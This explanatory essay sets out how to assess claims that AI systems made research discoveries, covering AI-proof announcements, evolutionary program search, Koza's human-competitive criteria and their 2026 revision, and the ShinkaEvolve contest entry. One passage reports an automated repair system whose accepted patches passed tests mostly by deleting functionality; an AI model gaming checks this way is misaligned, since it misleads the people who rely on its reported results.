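# How to judge whether an AI system has made a genuine research contribution

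## What is being claimed when an AI system is said to have made a discovery

An AI discovery, in current usage, is a result produced by a computer system that someone presents as new knowledge, such as a proof of a conjecture, a better algorithm, a circuit design or a finding about a gene. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP settled an algebra question that had been open since the 1930s. Engineers in the same decade used simulated evolution to design electrical filters, and by 2009 a laboratory robot named Adam was running its own experiments on yeast genes. Since 2025 most such claims have concerned large language models, programs that continue a text by predicting its next word or word fragment, and the claims have grown quickly. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) gives a timeline for 2026 that starts in January with proofs of minor open problems and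 reaches the Riemann hypothesis in November.

For example, OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an internal model had disproved a conjecture about distances between points. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős's rescaled grid does slightly better, with n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for a constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks to zero as n grows, so the count rises only a little faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, which implies an upper bound of n^(1+o(1)). The model's proof gives, for infinitely many n, arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

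OpenAI said that outside mathematicians had checked this proof and that it settled an open problem, which is a claim that the result is true and new. It described the problem as "solved autonomously by AI", which is a claim about who did the work. It also described the abilities behind the proof as part of its "path toward more automated research", which is a claim about where research as a whole is heading.

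The claim that a proof is correct and new needs different evidence from the claim that an AI system did the work. A competent reader can settle the first from the proof and the existing literature, without knowing where the proof came from. The second depends on the history of the run, including who picked the problem, what the prompt contained, how many attempts people threw away, and whether anyone repaired the argument afterwards. In the unit-distance case, that history comes mainly from OpenAI. The company reported that it had tried a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems, with no training or search machinery aimed at this one, and it published an abridged version of the model's reasoning.

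The claim about automation is the hardest to support, because no single proof can establish it. Liu divides mathematical research into a loop of six stages: proposing conjectures, solving problems, verifying solutions, understanding why they work, communicating them and applying them. The AI systems in Liu's notes address solving and verifying. Tao's *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), an essay from his lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, likewise treats problem solving as one component of the profession and theory building as at least as important. OpenAI supports the link to automation by arguing that a model able to keep a long argument coherent and connect distant fields would also be useful in biology or engineering. That is plausible, but it is a hypothesis about transfer that a geometry proof does not test. OpenAI added that people still choose the problems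 that matter and interpret the results.

### How the systems work

What it means for a machine to have produced something depends on the machine. Genetic programming, like other forms of evolutionary computation, improves a population of candidate solutions by repeated variation and selection. Its candidates are computer programs, or designs that programs build.

In genetic programming, as Koza and Poli describe it in *A Genetic Programming Tutorial*, a person first supplies the inputs, constants and basic operations that programs can use, a measure for scoring the programs, settings such as the population size, and a rule for stopping. The computer generates a population of random programs, nearly all of which perform very badly, then runs and scores each one. It picks parents at random, favoring those with better scores. It copies some parents unchanged. Crossover swaps randomly chosen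 parts of two parents, and mutation replaces a random part of one parent with new random code. The computer then scores the new generation and repeats the cycle.

In one worked example, genetic programming is used to find a formula that matches x² + x + 1 for x between −1 and 1, using only x, numerical constants and the four arithmetic operations. Suppose two parent formulas are x·x + 3 and 2·(x + 1). If crossover swaps the 3 in the first for the (x + 1) in the second, one offspring is x·x + (x + 1), so the procedure would have produced exactly the target formula without using algebra.

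*Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010) describes an optical design run in which the best first-generation candidate was a single lens that focused light very roughly. The run ended with a four-lens system that met the full specification and fell within the scope of a 1940 patent. A filter circuit grew from one capacitor to a seven-rung ladder of components, within the scope of a 1917 patent. Koza calls a result "human-competitive" if it meets at least one of eight written criteria, which were tightened in a 2026 revision. Nobody intervenes during a typical run, but the user defines success through the fitness measure.

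Language-model program search keeps this loop but changes the source of variation. The best-documented example is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system described in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025). A language model takes some of the better programs so far and writes altered versions of them, then an evaluator runs each version and returns a score. An evaluator is whatever scores a system's output, whether a program, an experiment or a person. In AlphaEvolve it is usually code that the user supplies, and it serves as the fitness measure.

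To find a network of 50 points with as many links as possible and no closed loop of three or four links, a traditional search would add and remove links one at a time and keep whatever improved the count. AlphaEvolve instead alters the program that generates the network. Elegant networks can often be described by short programs, so a search among programs tends to avoid messy, inferior networks. In the mode that Georgiev and colleagues used most, each program is itself a search procedure that runs for a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, and is scored by the best object it finds. One slow, compute-heavy call to the language model can therefore start a search that tests millions of candidates with little compute.

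The method works best where the score can rise in small steps towards the answer, and it sometimes struggles elsewhere. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reports that the method improved slightly on the best known result for 23 of the 67 problems the team tried, equalled it on 36 and fell short on the rest. So on more than half of the problems, it found a good answer that was not an advance.

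Proofs are harder to improve step by step against a score, since an argument with one false step proves nothing. Researchers have built agents to work on proofs. An agent is a language model with software that lets it run programs, search the literature and keep notes. In Rethlas, one of the systems Liu describes, one agent writes a proof in ordinary mathematical English as a chain of lemmas. A second agent, which starts afresh and sees none of the reasoning behind the proof, checks it and lists errors and gaps. The first agent revises the proof until the second finds none. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the underlying model, this loop produced a correct proof about algebraic groups in 44 minutes, where GPT-5.5 Pro alone had given a wrong one.

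The referee in that loop is also a language model and can miss mistakes. Lean removes this weakness by having a small trusted program, the kernel, check every step of a proof. People or models write the definitions, statements and proofs in Lean as code. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses Lean to grade AI attempts at open problems. It accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the statement that was set, uses only permitted axioms and passes when the kernel checks it from scratch. The check covers the formal statement, which is the theorem as written in Lean and may differ from the question mathematicians had in mind.

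Some systems combine evolution with proof checking. AlphaProof Nexus, also from Google DeepMind, evolves a population of unfinished Lean proofs. Adamczewski (2026) explains in *OEIS Open* that unfinished proofs have no objective score, so other language models rank the drafts for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and Lean checks a draft once it has no gaps left.

In experimental science, the evaluator is often a physical measurement, which is slower and noisier than a program. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the field back to Adam, a robot that King's team built. Adam represented competing hypotheses about yeast genes in logical form, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robotics and revised the probability of each hypothesis. Its successor, Eve, screened compounds in the early stages of drug discovery. Newer systems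 use language models for many of these steps. One of them, The AI Scientist, goes from an idea through code and data analysis to a manuscript and a simulated peer review, without laboratory experiments.

King distinguishes an assistant that works under close human direction, an agent that runs a computational workflow, a self-driving laboratory that chooses and performs physical experiments within a set domain, and a full AI Scientist, which also forms hypotheses and revises them based on results. Headlines about a discovery "by AI" can refer to any of these. By his definitions, neither writing a research paper nor making scientifically valuable predictions is enough to make a model an AI Scientist.

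### Why forecasters watch discoveries

People forecasting when AI could do research by itself have plenty of benchmark scores to look at. But a benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, usually with answers that somebody already knows, and if those answers get into a model's training data, a high score may reflect memory. An open problem has no complete solution to memorise. Adamczewski regards this as a secondary benefit. For him, the main one is that open problems show whether AI can extend a field, and he and Bloom write that success on them "directly measures what we ultimately want to know". Questions with known answers can also guard against memorisation if the answers stay private. First Proof, a project Tao singles out as an independent assessment, uses research problems whose solutions the contributors have never posted online.

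An open problem doesn't protect against memorized answers if its solution was already in print. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model, produced proofs for several Erdős problems. One of them, number 397, had appeared on a 2012 selection test for China's International Mathematical Olympiad team. A reader can't tell from the proof alone whether the model reasoned its way to the answer or had seen it in training, so the result is no more useful to a forecaster than a score on a leaked benchmark. Finding a forgotten solution is useful, but it is evidence of search and recall.

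Whether a solution is already in print is also a matter of degree. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum that runs from reproducing a known solution towards recombining published techniques in a way that would count as legitimate research if a person did it. They concede that it can be hard to place a given solution on this spectrum. Once someone publishes a solution, later models may learn it, so their solutions may be reproductions.

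The claim that an AI system made a discovery is also weaker if a person supplied the key step. Ernest Ryu, a mathematician then at the University of California, Los Angeles, spent about 12 hours over three days in October 2025 working with ChatGPT on a simplified version of a question about an optimisation method from 1983. According to Quanta Magazine, the model kept producing wrong proofs with interesting steps in them. Ryu checked the steps, kept the correct ones and put them into a new prompt, and within a few more days he had a proof of the full result. The theorem is true and new, but we don't know how far the model would have got without someone to sort its good ideas from its bad ones, which is what matters for forecasting automated research.

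Such help is easy to leave out of an announcement. Tao observes that public evidence about AI in mathematics frequently omits the number of attempts, the amount of human assistance, the computing power spent and the overlap with earlier literature. A reader who wants to know what a discovery is worth as evidence has to recover those facts, and can do so in this order:

1. Establish that the result is correct and that it answers the question people actually asked.
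2. Search for earlier work that already contains the result, perhaps in another field or under another name.
3. Find out how hard capable people had tried before, and whether the baseline, the best existing result used for comparison, was a strong one.
4. Separate the steps that came from the system from those of the people who chose the problem, wrote the prompts, corrected the drafts and explained the outcome.
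5. Count the failed attempts behind the success and add up what all of them cost.
6. Ask specialists whether the result changes what their field knows or does.

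## The human-competitive criteria of evolutionary computation and their 2026 revision

Evolutionary computation has had written criteria for judging a machine's result since at least 1999, when John Koza, widely regarded as the father of genetic programming, discussed them in a book with three co-authors. He distrusted the usual demonstrations. As he explained in *Definition of "Human-Competitive"* (2003), researchers in artificial intelligence often showed off their methods on toy problems that nobody outside their own circle cared about. He wanted machine results to stand comparison with work that scientists, engineers and patent offices had already accepted. By his criteria, a result is human-competitive if at least one of these statements is true of it:

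- **A.** It matches an invention that someone patented in the past, improves on a patented invention, or could earn a patent today as a new invention.
- **B.** It equals or beats a result that counted as new science when a peer-reviewed journal published it.
- **C.** It equals or beats a result in a database or archive that an internationally recognised panel of scientists maintains.
- **D.** It deserves publication as a new scientific result, whether or not a machine produced it.
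- **E.** It equals or beats the latest human solution to a long-standing problem on which people have made a series of improvements.
- **F.** It equals or beats a result that its field regarded as an achievement at the time of its discovery.
- **G.** It solves a problem whose difficulty nobody in the field would dispute.
- **H.** It holds its own, or wins, in a regulated competition against human players or programs that people wrote.

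A result needs to meet only one of the eight criteria to count as human-competitive, and the criteria differ a good deal in strength. Only D always requires something new. A machine can meet A, B, C, E, F or H by matching what people have already done, and G does not require that the difficult problem was still open. The phrase "holds its own" in H is especially generous. Koza's 2010 list of human-competitive results includes a soccer-playing program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written programs at the 1998 RoboCup competition.

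### The arm's-length standard

Koza defended the criteria on the grounds that they were at arm's length from artificial intelligence, machine learning and genetic programming. A result had to earn the label on the same terms as a person's work, and it was not enough that researchers in those fields found it interesting. Engineers who would be unimpressed by a circuit if a colleague had designed it should be just as unimpressed if a program had.

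The Humies, the yearly awards for human-competitive results at the Genetic and Evolutionary Computation Conference (GECCO), have used Koza's definition since 2004, but they state the arm's-length standard differently. Koza wanted the yardstick to be independent of a field, whereas the organisers rule out any yardstick that rests on the opinion of the author, the author's university or company, or the author's close associates.

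A problem can attract independent interest and still be a toy problem of the kind Koza complained about. Suppose one group invents a test problem for optimisation methods, and other groups in evolutionary computation, with no ties to the first, compete on it for ten years. Their interest is independent of the inventors, so the problem arguably meets the prize's wording, even if nobody outside the field has any use for the answer.

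Under either version of the criteria, a company's praise for its own model's proof carries no weight. Erdős's unit-distance question had been open since 1946, which matters a lot because mathematicians considered it worth asking long before any company had a model to promote.

Criterion G is the most open to wishful thinking, since authors tend to see their own problems as difficult. The organisers accepted an entry that relied on G alone only if it included a clear and convincing argument that the difficulty was indisputable, and they now apply the same rule to G's successor. The human-competitive standard only determines whose opinion of a result's worth should count, so a result can meet it and still be wrong, or owe most of its quality to the people who set up the run.

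### Entering and judging

Authors nominate themselves for the Humies. The result must come from some form of evolutionary computation and must have appeared in the refereed literature within the past year. Conference papers count, as do papers that a publisher has accepted in final form. Entrants submit the paper with a text file of 11 items, in which they list the letters of the criteria they claim, explain why the result meets them, and argue that theirs is the best entry. The organisers warn entrants that the judges will rely mainly on the explanation and the argument.

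The judges then choose finalists, who each get ten minutes, live or on video, to explain why their result qualifies and why it should win. Describing the work itself is "decidedly secondary", because the judges already know the paper. Judges recuse themselves when they have close ties to a finalist. Koza sponsors the prize money of $10,000 a year. In 2025, according to Erik Goodman's report in SIGEvolution's *Volume 18, Issue 3* (2025), the judges picked eight finalists from 15 entries and made four awards.

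So the authors make the case, and specialists in evolutionary computation decide whether it succeeds. The organisers describe no step in which a judge reruns the system or hears from someone who disputes the claim. They do post every entry permanently on the web, so outsiders can check it later. The ShinkaEvolve entry below illustrates why this is worth doing.

### The four criteria since 2026

For the 2026 competition the organisers replaced the eight criteria with four. One is still enough:

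- **A.** The result could earn a patent today as a new invention.
- **B.** A peer-reviewed scientific journal has published it as a new scientific result, for reasons that do not depend on its evolutionary origin.
- **C.** It is better than the latest human solution to a problem that is long-standing or was previously unsolved, and whose difficulty is beyond dispute.
- **D.** It wins a regulated competition against human players or programs that people wrote.

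The revision changed the letters of the criteria, so the old and new versions are easy to confuse. The Humies' *Human-Competitive Awards 2004 – Present* lists both sets, which correspond as follows.

| Before 2026 | Since 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| A: matches an old patent, improves on one, or is patentable today | A: patentable today | Matching an old patent no longer counts. An improvement counts only if it is patentable itself |
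| B: equals or beats a result that a journal once published as new | No counterpart | Reproducing a published result no longer counts |
| C: equals or beats an entry in an expert-run database | No counterpart | Beating a database record counts only if the result meets one of the four new criteria |
| D: publishable as a new result | B: published in a peer-reviewed journal as a new result | "Publishable" became "published", and a conference paper is not enough |
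| E: equals or beats the latest human solution to a long-standing problem | C: better than the latest human solution | A tie no longer counts, and the problem must also be indisputably difficult |
| F: equals or beats an achievement of its time | No counterpart | Past achievements no longer serve as the yardstick |
| G: solves an indisputably difficult problem | C, merged with old E | Solving the problem is not enough if people already have an equally good solution |
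| H: holds its own or wins in a competition | D: wins | A respectable placing no longer counts |

Under the old criteria, a machine could qualify in 1996 by matching a result from 1917. All four new criteria compare it with the present, so its result has to be new, better than what people can currently do, or first in a contest.

The new criteria are not uniformly strict, however. A journal can publish a new result of little importance, and new criterion B does not consider how hard the problem was or how the result compares with human work. B is at least easy to check, since judges only need to confirm that the article exists, whereas "publishable" left them to guess what a referee would have said. But B excludes work published at conferences instead of in journals, which in computer science includes much of the best. New criterion C is also unclear, because a previously unsolved problem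 has no human solution for a machine to beat. Presumably the organisers mean the best partial answer or the best known bound.

The organisers also attached three conditions. One is that authors must now describe a result in enough methodological detail to make it credible that others could reproduce it. The Humies' 2025 call for entries already required papers to contain enough information for independent replication, but that was a rule about papers, and the requirement is now part of the definition of "human-competitive". This matters for claims about AI companies' internal models, because the condition seems to be about rerunning the method, which is separate from checking the result. Nobody outside OpenAI could rerun the model that found the unit-distance proof.

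The judges must also consider novelty and impact when they choose among qualifying entries. This partly makes up for the lenience of criterion B, but only for the awards, since an unremarkable journal article can still earn the "human-competitive" label.

The last condition concerns deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, on which language models depend. If a result seems to be human-competitive mainly because of deep learning that is not evolutionary, the judges assess it by how it uses or contributes to evolutionary computation. In 2026 the organisers also narrowed the definition from "an automatically created result" to a result created by some form of evolutionary computation. Read literally, the definition no longer covers a proof that a language model writes without any evolutionary search, though a reader can still ask the four questions about such a proof.

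The organisers give no reason for the revision in the call for entries or on the awards page. They say only that they revised the criteria for 2026 and that the former ones no longer apply. Goodman, a judge in 2025, described the eight criteria in his report that autumn and invited entries for 2026 without mentioning any change.

One possible motive for the revision is that matching people had become too easy. Martin Monperrus goes further and calls the whole concept obsolete, because AI now outperforms people at most digital tasks and the interesting question is where a person can still compete with it. Another argument is that a genetic programming run contains no library of patents, so it cannot have looked up a patented circuit that it arrives at, whereas a language model may have been trained on the patent. Matching an old result is therefore much weaker evidence about a system that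 includes a language model. This is a good reason to drop the old criteria, whether or not it was the organisers' reason.

### Two of Koza's results under both sets

The following two results predate the prize, so nobody had to judge them by the 2026 rules, but they show how the two sets of criteria differ.

In 1996, Koza and three colleagues used genetic programming to design a low-pass filter, a circuit that lets low frequencies through and blocks high ones. They specified how evenly it should pass the wanted frequencies and how strongly it should suppress the others, and the run produced the seven-rung ladder described earlier. Each rung has an inductor in the path of the signal and a capacitor leading to ground. The circuit infringes George Campbell's 1917 patent, which counted in its favour under old criterion A because an inventor had once earned a patent for the same thing.

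The filter fails all four new criteria. It cannot be patented as a new invention because it falls within an old one. A journal could publish the method that found the filter, but could not present the filter itself as a new scientific result. The filter is not better than the latest human solution. Koza's specification was equivalent to that of a fifth-order elliptic filter, a type that Wilhelm Cauer had patented in the 1930s, so engineers had long had a design that met the same requirements. The filter also won no competition. The run is still good evidence that evolution can find a working circuit from a specification.

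The second result concerns controllers, devices that keep a machine or process at a desired setting by comparing its output with the target and adjusting the input. The most familiar kind, the PID controller, responds to the current error, the error accumulated over time and the rate at which the error is changing. Engineers decide how much weight to give each of the three by using published tuning rules, notably the Ziegler–Nichols and Åström–Hägglund rules. In 2002, Martin Keane, Koza and Matthew Streeter used genetic programming to produce tuning rules that outperformed both, as well as three controllers with a different structure that outperformed PID controllers tuned with the established rules.

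The United States granted them patent 6,847,851 on this work in 2005. The patent satisfies both old criterion A and new criterion A, which requires only that a result could earn a patent. It also clearly meets the arm's-length standard, because a patent examiner has no stake in whether genetic programming looks impressive. However, an examiner tests whether an invention is new and not obvious, and a patent does not show that anyone has installed the controller. Whether the work would also meet new criterion C depends on whether the rules it beat were the best that people had at the time, which the patent does not establish.

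Another group of results falls between the filter and the controllers. Koza describes twelve patented circuits and lenses whose function genetic programming duplicated. Ten of the twelve evolved designs did not infringe the patents. Some of the ten used the inventor's principle in a structure outside the wording of the patent, and others did the same job in a way the inventor had not thought of. All twelve satisfied the old criterion A. Each of the ten would satisfy the new one only if it was patentable in its own right, which is a harder test than not infringing someone else's patent. Koza counted only two patentable new inventions, the tuning rules and the new controllers.

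### ShinkaEvolve and the competition criterion

ShinkaEvolve, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, is a language-model program search system like AlphaEvolve. In their entry for the 2026 Humies, Lange, Imajuku and Cetin claimed new criterion C, mainly for a circle-packing record, and new criterion D, for a programming contest. The contest claim is more instructive because it depends on what "wins" means.

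The ICFP Programming Contest is an annual event attached to the International Conference on Functional Programming. In 2025, teams had 72 hours to map an unseen maze of six-sided rooms. A team submitted a route as a list of doors to go through and received the label of each room along the way. There were only four labels, so many rooms looked the same. On each problem, teams that used fewer queries ranked higher.

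Unagi, a team of six, decided to ask very few questions and work out the map by computation. They wrote the rules of the maze and all the labels they had received as one large logical formula, then ran a SAT solver, which searches for true-or-false values that make a formula true. Any solution it finds is a map consistent with the labels. A solver can take seconds or hours on the same puzzle depending on how the formula is written, and Unagi's version was too slow on large mazes.

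One of the six, Takuya Akiba, works at Sakana AI. His *ShinkaEvolve in Action* (Akiba, 2025) describes how the team gave ShinkaEvolve their handwritten code for producing the formula, with the solver's running time as the fitness measure. The system ran 320 trials for about $60. The solver's time fell from 127 seconds to 13 for a 24-room maze, and from 2.86 seconds to 0.44 for an 18-room maze. The most important change was an extra kind of variable. The team's formula had variables meaning "door 1 of room A connects to door 2 of room B". The evolved version added variables meaning "door 1 of room A leads to room B", so the solver could determine which rooms were neighbours before determining which doors joined them. The team later used the same idea by hand in solvers for other problems.

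Lange and colleagues argue that this direct contribution to a first-place finish satisfies the criterion. Part of their case is sound. The contest has a long history, independent organisers and public results. A winning team used code that ShinkaEvolve had evolved, the speedup is large, and the team has published its source code.

The entry omits several facts that bear on the rest of the case. It reports that Unagi won first place overall, but the ICFP Programming Contest's *Prizes* page lists two teams, MOYOU and Unagi, under first prize. A third team won the lightning division, which ranks teams after the first 24 hours, the stage for which Unagi had built the evolved solver. Unagi were also a strong team without ShinkaEvolve. They won first place in 2019, according to the ICFP Programming Contest's *Final Results* (2019), and a fellow competitor calls them "multi-year champions" in *ICFPC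 2025* (2025).

Team Unagi's technical notes help in judging how much the evolved code mattered. The final ranking rested on ten problems. The team's surviving solutions to five of them began with the lightning-round solver, which recovered the basic layout of the maze before a second program worked out the rest. Its solutions to the other five came from separate solvers that tackled the whole puzzle at once. Lange and colleagues credit ShinkaEvolve with making the largest mazes, which had 30 rooms, solvable in realistic time. According to the team's notes, however, the team still could not solve that size consistently during the lightning round, and went ahead only when the labels it received happened to be favourable. It solved them reliably, in about six minutes, after adding parallel computation and a mixture of solver settings.

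Nobody can say whether Unagi would have finished first without the speedup, because the team never competed without it. The shared prize makes the entry's phrase "a decisive advantage over competing teams" hard to defend. But if the top two were nearly tied, a modest gain on a few problems could have been what kept Unagi in first place.

Even if the speedup was indispensable, it does not follow that the system won. Unagi could not have entered without CaDiCaL, an existing SAT solver, yet nobody would say that CaDiCaL won the contest. New criterion D applies to a result that "wins", and the evolved code was not a contestant. Six people chose the strategy, wrote the first version, built the other solvers and submitted the answers. Akiba also describes the work as a collaboration in which people set the overall strategy and the AI searched for improvements within it. The claim would also fail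 under the old wording, since a component neither wins a competition nor holds its own in one.

The contest is also a poor way to compare machines with people. The ICFP Programming Contest's *Rules* let anyone enter, in teams of any size, using any language on any platform, and Akiba notes that contestants may use AI tools. Lange and colleagues say that most teams relied entirely on human-written code, but give no count. *ICFPC 2025* describes trying ChatGPT and Gemini without much benefit.

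The claim also does not fully meet the arm's-length standard. The ranking comes from independent organisers, but the account of what ShinkaEvolve contributed to it comes from a Sakana AI employee who was on the team. Lange and colleagues refer the judges to that account for details of the contest, and they filed a printout of Sakana AI's blog post as the second paper in their entry.

Sakana AI reports that another of its systems, ALE-Agent, won a contest against 804 people on the Japanese programming site AtCoder. In 2025 an agent from OpenAI came second in a world championship on the same site. Second place there would easily have counted as holding its own under old criterion H, but it doesn't count under new criterion D.

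ShinkaEvolve also raises the question behind the deep-learning condition, since language models write every change to its programs. One could test what evolution added by giving the same models the same 320 trials without letting them build on the better programs from earlier trials, but Lange and colleagues report no such comparison for the contest run. They point instead to the system's archive of past programs, its selection of parents and its rejection of programs too similar to earlier ones, all of which come from evolutionary computation.

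ShinkaEvolve was a finalist but won no prize. The gold award went to AutoNumerics-Zero, which searches for better ways to compute mathematical functions. The Humies organisers publish the outcome of each entry without the judges' reasoning, so outsiders cannot tell whether the judges rejected ShinkaEvolve's claim to have won a contest or accepted it and preferred other entries.

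## The record of the human-competitive results

Koza counted 76 results produced by genetic programming up to 2009 that met at least one of the eight old criteria. They come from about twenty fields, including antennas, quantum computing, chess and software repair. The Humies judges had given awards to 31 of them. Patents were involved in 31 results, some of which also won awards. In 29 of the patent cases, genetic programming re-created an invention that had already been patented. The other two are the tuning rules and controllers that earned a new patent in 2005.

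The total depends on what counts as one result. Koza and two colleagues re-created six patented lens systems in a single project, which won one silver award, and the list counts them as six results. It also counts three game-playing programs that shared a bronze award as three results.

Koza also had a stake in the count. He wrote the criteria, decided which results met them, and was an author of about half the results on the list. Many of the results can still be judged against an independent standard, because a patent office had accepted the human version long before. But the list contains only successes, so it can't show how often genetic programming failed.

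### Computing power and results

Koza's group used five computer systems between 1987 and 2002, and he recorded how many human-competitive results came from each. He measured the systems' speed in petacycles per day, where a petacycle is 10¹⁵ processor clock cycles.

| System | Years | Petacycles per day | Results | Most advanced kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Texas Instruments LISP machine | 1987–1994 | 0.00216 | 0 | Toy problems |
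| 64-node Transtech | 1994–1997 | 0.02 | 2 | Results unrelated to patents |
| 64-node Parsytec | 1995–2000 | 0.44 | 12 | Re-created 20th-century patents |
| 70-node Alpha | 1999–2001 | 3.2 | 2 | Circuits complete with physical layout |
| 1,000-node Pentium II | 2000–2002 | 30 | 12 | Re-created patents from 2000 and 2001 |

The group's typical runs at the time lasted 3.4 days. The two patentable inventions came from a run of almost 29 days on the last machine. Koza treats this longer run as another tenfold increase in computing power, and he concludes that each such increase brought a better kind of result, from toy problems to new inventions.

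The Parsytec and Pentium systems each produced 12 human-competitive results, although the Pentium system was about 68 times faster. The Alpha system was seven times faster than the Parsytec and produced two. The Parsytec was in use for longer than the Pentium system, so the Pentium system produced more results per year, but only about twice as many.

Koza could fairly reply that the later results were harder, but his ranking of difficulty is shaky because it partly depends on dates. Nobody could have re-created a patent from 2001 on a machine that went out of use in 2000, however easy the invention was. The group's methods also changed along with its machines. In 1996 it began to evolve instructions for growing a circuit from a single wire, which allowed it to take on circuit design, and the tables don't separate the effect of that idea from that of faster hardware. Koza claims only a broad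 correlation. He warns that cycles on different machines are hard to compare, and that simulating circuits or lenses took most of the computing time for most of the results.

The twelve re-created designs mentioned earlier are six circuits patented in 2000 and 2001 and six lens systems patented from 1940 to 2000. In each group, only one evolved design infringed the original patent. Koza's explanation is that a specification usually has many solutions, and a patent protects only one of them.

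Only one of the six circuits infringed, which is useful evidence that the runs were not simply converging on known answers. But the rate was higher across all the re-created patents. By 2003 Koza's group had 21 such results, including the six circuits, and 11 of them infringed. Among the other 15, 10 infringed. Many of those 15 were early inventions, such as Campbell's 1917 filter, and perhaps there are fewer ways to design around the patent on a simple device.

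### The winners of 2004 to 2013

*Analyzing a Decade of Human-Competitive (“HUMIE”) Winners* (Kannappan, Spector and colleagues, 2014) records the algorithm, the type of problem, the setting and the criteria met for each of the 42 entries that won awards in the first ten years of the Humies.

| Old criterion, in brief | Winners meeting it |
|---|---|
| A: patented or patentable | 10 |
| B: equals a published result | 20 |
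| C: equals a database entry | 8 |
| D: publishable as new | 29 |
| E: equals the latest human solution | 25 |
| F: equals a past achievement | 25 |
| G: indisputably difficult | 26 |
| H: holds its own in a competition | 9 |

The counts add up to 152, or about 3.6 criteria per winner. Three winners met seven of the eight criteria, and four met only one. Entrants choose which criteria to claim, so these figures probably reflect their views more than the judges'. Thirteen winners are not listed as meeting criterion D, the only old criterion that always required something new.

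Of the winners, 22 used genetic programming and 15 used genetic algorithms, which evolve fixed lists of values instead of programs. Design was the most common type of problem, with 20 winners, followed by optimisation with eight. Kannappan and colleagues use "design" broadly, to cover game strategies as well as antennas. They infer that evolutionary computation may be especially good at designing things from scratch.

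That fits Koza's view of where the method should do well, which includes problems where the shape of the solution is unknown, an approximate answer is acceptable and a good simulator exists. But a list of winners can't establish that view, because if half of all the entries were design problems, we would expect about half of the winners to be too, even if the method had no advantage on them. The losing entries are public, but Kannappan and colleagues did not compare the winners with them.

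The study is also an insider's account, as its authors acknowledge. Two of them, Lee Spector and Moshe Sipper, had won eight Humies between them, and Spector had served as a judge. The chapter came out of a workshop on genetic programming that was mostly by invitation and reviewed invited speakers' papers less strictly than other venues did, according to Sipper and Moore (2020) in *Genetic Programming Theory and Practice*. The prize still draws its judges from a small community. The Humies' *Call For Entries* for 2027 lists six judges, including Spector and Emma Hart, who shared a bronze award in 2018.

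### Criticism of the label

Kannappan and colleagues respond to a 2012 paper by Kiri Wagstaff, a machine learning researcher, who argued that her field had lost touch with the problems it was supposed to solve. Researchers competed for the best score on standard data sets about irises or mushrooms, she wrote, with no visible effect on botany or mycology. One of her remarks applies directly to the Humies, though she did not single them out: "human-level performance is not the gold standard." She thought systems should instead perform well enough to make a difference in the world, and she proposed goals such as a legal decision that relies on a machine learning analysis, or $100 million saved through better decisions.

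The reply to Wagstaff is that the Humies winners already do what she wanted. Kannappan and colleagues say that most of them drew on expertise in a real problem, and often on experts. This is true of some winners, such as a classifier for defects in semiconductor wafers that Sipper developed with an industrial partner. However, 33 of the 42 winners came from purely academic settings, and six were about games, including two solvers for the card game FreeCell. The study also doesn't record whether anyone outside the winning teams used the results, which is what Wagstaff was asking about.

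People who used genetic programming also had doubts, as Sipper and Moore found when they reviewed summaries of 15 years of the workshop. In 2006 participants observed that "pure" genetic programming often could not solve real problems without additions. In 2007 they said that its successes still came mostly from expert researchers, and that novices could not apply it to large problems. According to the 2010 summary, "the toy problems are gone", but genetic programming did not always solve problems of interest. By 2012 participants agreed that the field had found a niche and was succeeding in business.

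The label has also led to exaggeration. Langdon (2018), in *Human-Competitive Awards 2018*, wrote that the work on show "by definition, is better than human", but under the old criteria a result could qualify by matching human work.

### What became of four results

An award shows that judges found a claim persuasive, while a result's later history can show whether it held up and whether anyone needed it. Three results that won gold medals and a well-known one that won no prize have had very different histories.

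**The NASA antenna.** Jason Lohn, Gregory Hornby and Derek Linden won gold in 2004 for an antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission. Their programs drew an antenna by adding straight pieces of wire, each with a chosen length and angle, and a simulator could then score the shape. The mission's three satellites launched in March 2006 with evolved antennas on board. NASA had to rely on the design, which is strong evidence that it worked, but this doesn't show that antenna engineers in general changed their methods. Participants in the 2005 workshop thought antenna design was unusually open to genetic programming because the field was still young.

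**Software repair.** Stephanie Forrest and three colleagues won gold in 2009 for a system that fixes bugs by evolving changes to a faulty program. It searches the working parts of the program for the missing code, so it reuses what the programmers already knew. The system is one of the four winners that met only one criterion. A later version won another award in 2012, the same year the group reported repairing 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source programs.

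In 2015, Zichao Qi and colleagues at MIT re-examined those repairs and judged only two of them correct. The system accepted any patch that passed the program's tests, and many patches simply deleted functionality. The headline result did not hold up, but research in the area continued. Sipper and Moore describe automated repair as an important emerging field at the 2016 workshop, and the 2023 gold award went to CryptOpt, which evolves faster versions of cryptographic code and verifies that they are correct.

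**Finite algebras.** A finite algebra is a finite set with one or more operations defined on it, like addition on the hours of a clock. Mathematicians want to know which functions they can build by writing expressions that combine the operations. One such function is the majority function, which takes three inputs and returns the value that appears at least twice. Searching all expressions in order of size finds the shortest one for a function, but usually takes an astronomical amount of time. A construction based on a known theorem is quick, but usually gives expressions of astronomical length.

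Spector, the mathematician David Clark and three others used genetic programming to find such expressions, and won gold in 2008. Kannappan and colleagues report that this method beat every earlier one by several orders of magnitude in either time or length. Clark then developed new theory from the work and published it in 2013 in the *International Journal of Algebra and Computation*. That is a good sign, because the referees of an algebra journal have no reason to care about evolutionary computation. A follow-up by a mathematician outside the original team would be stronger evidence.

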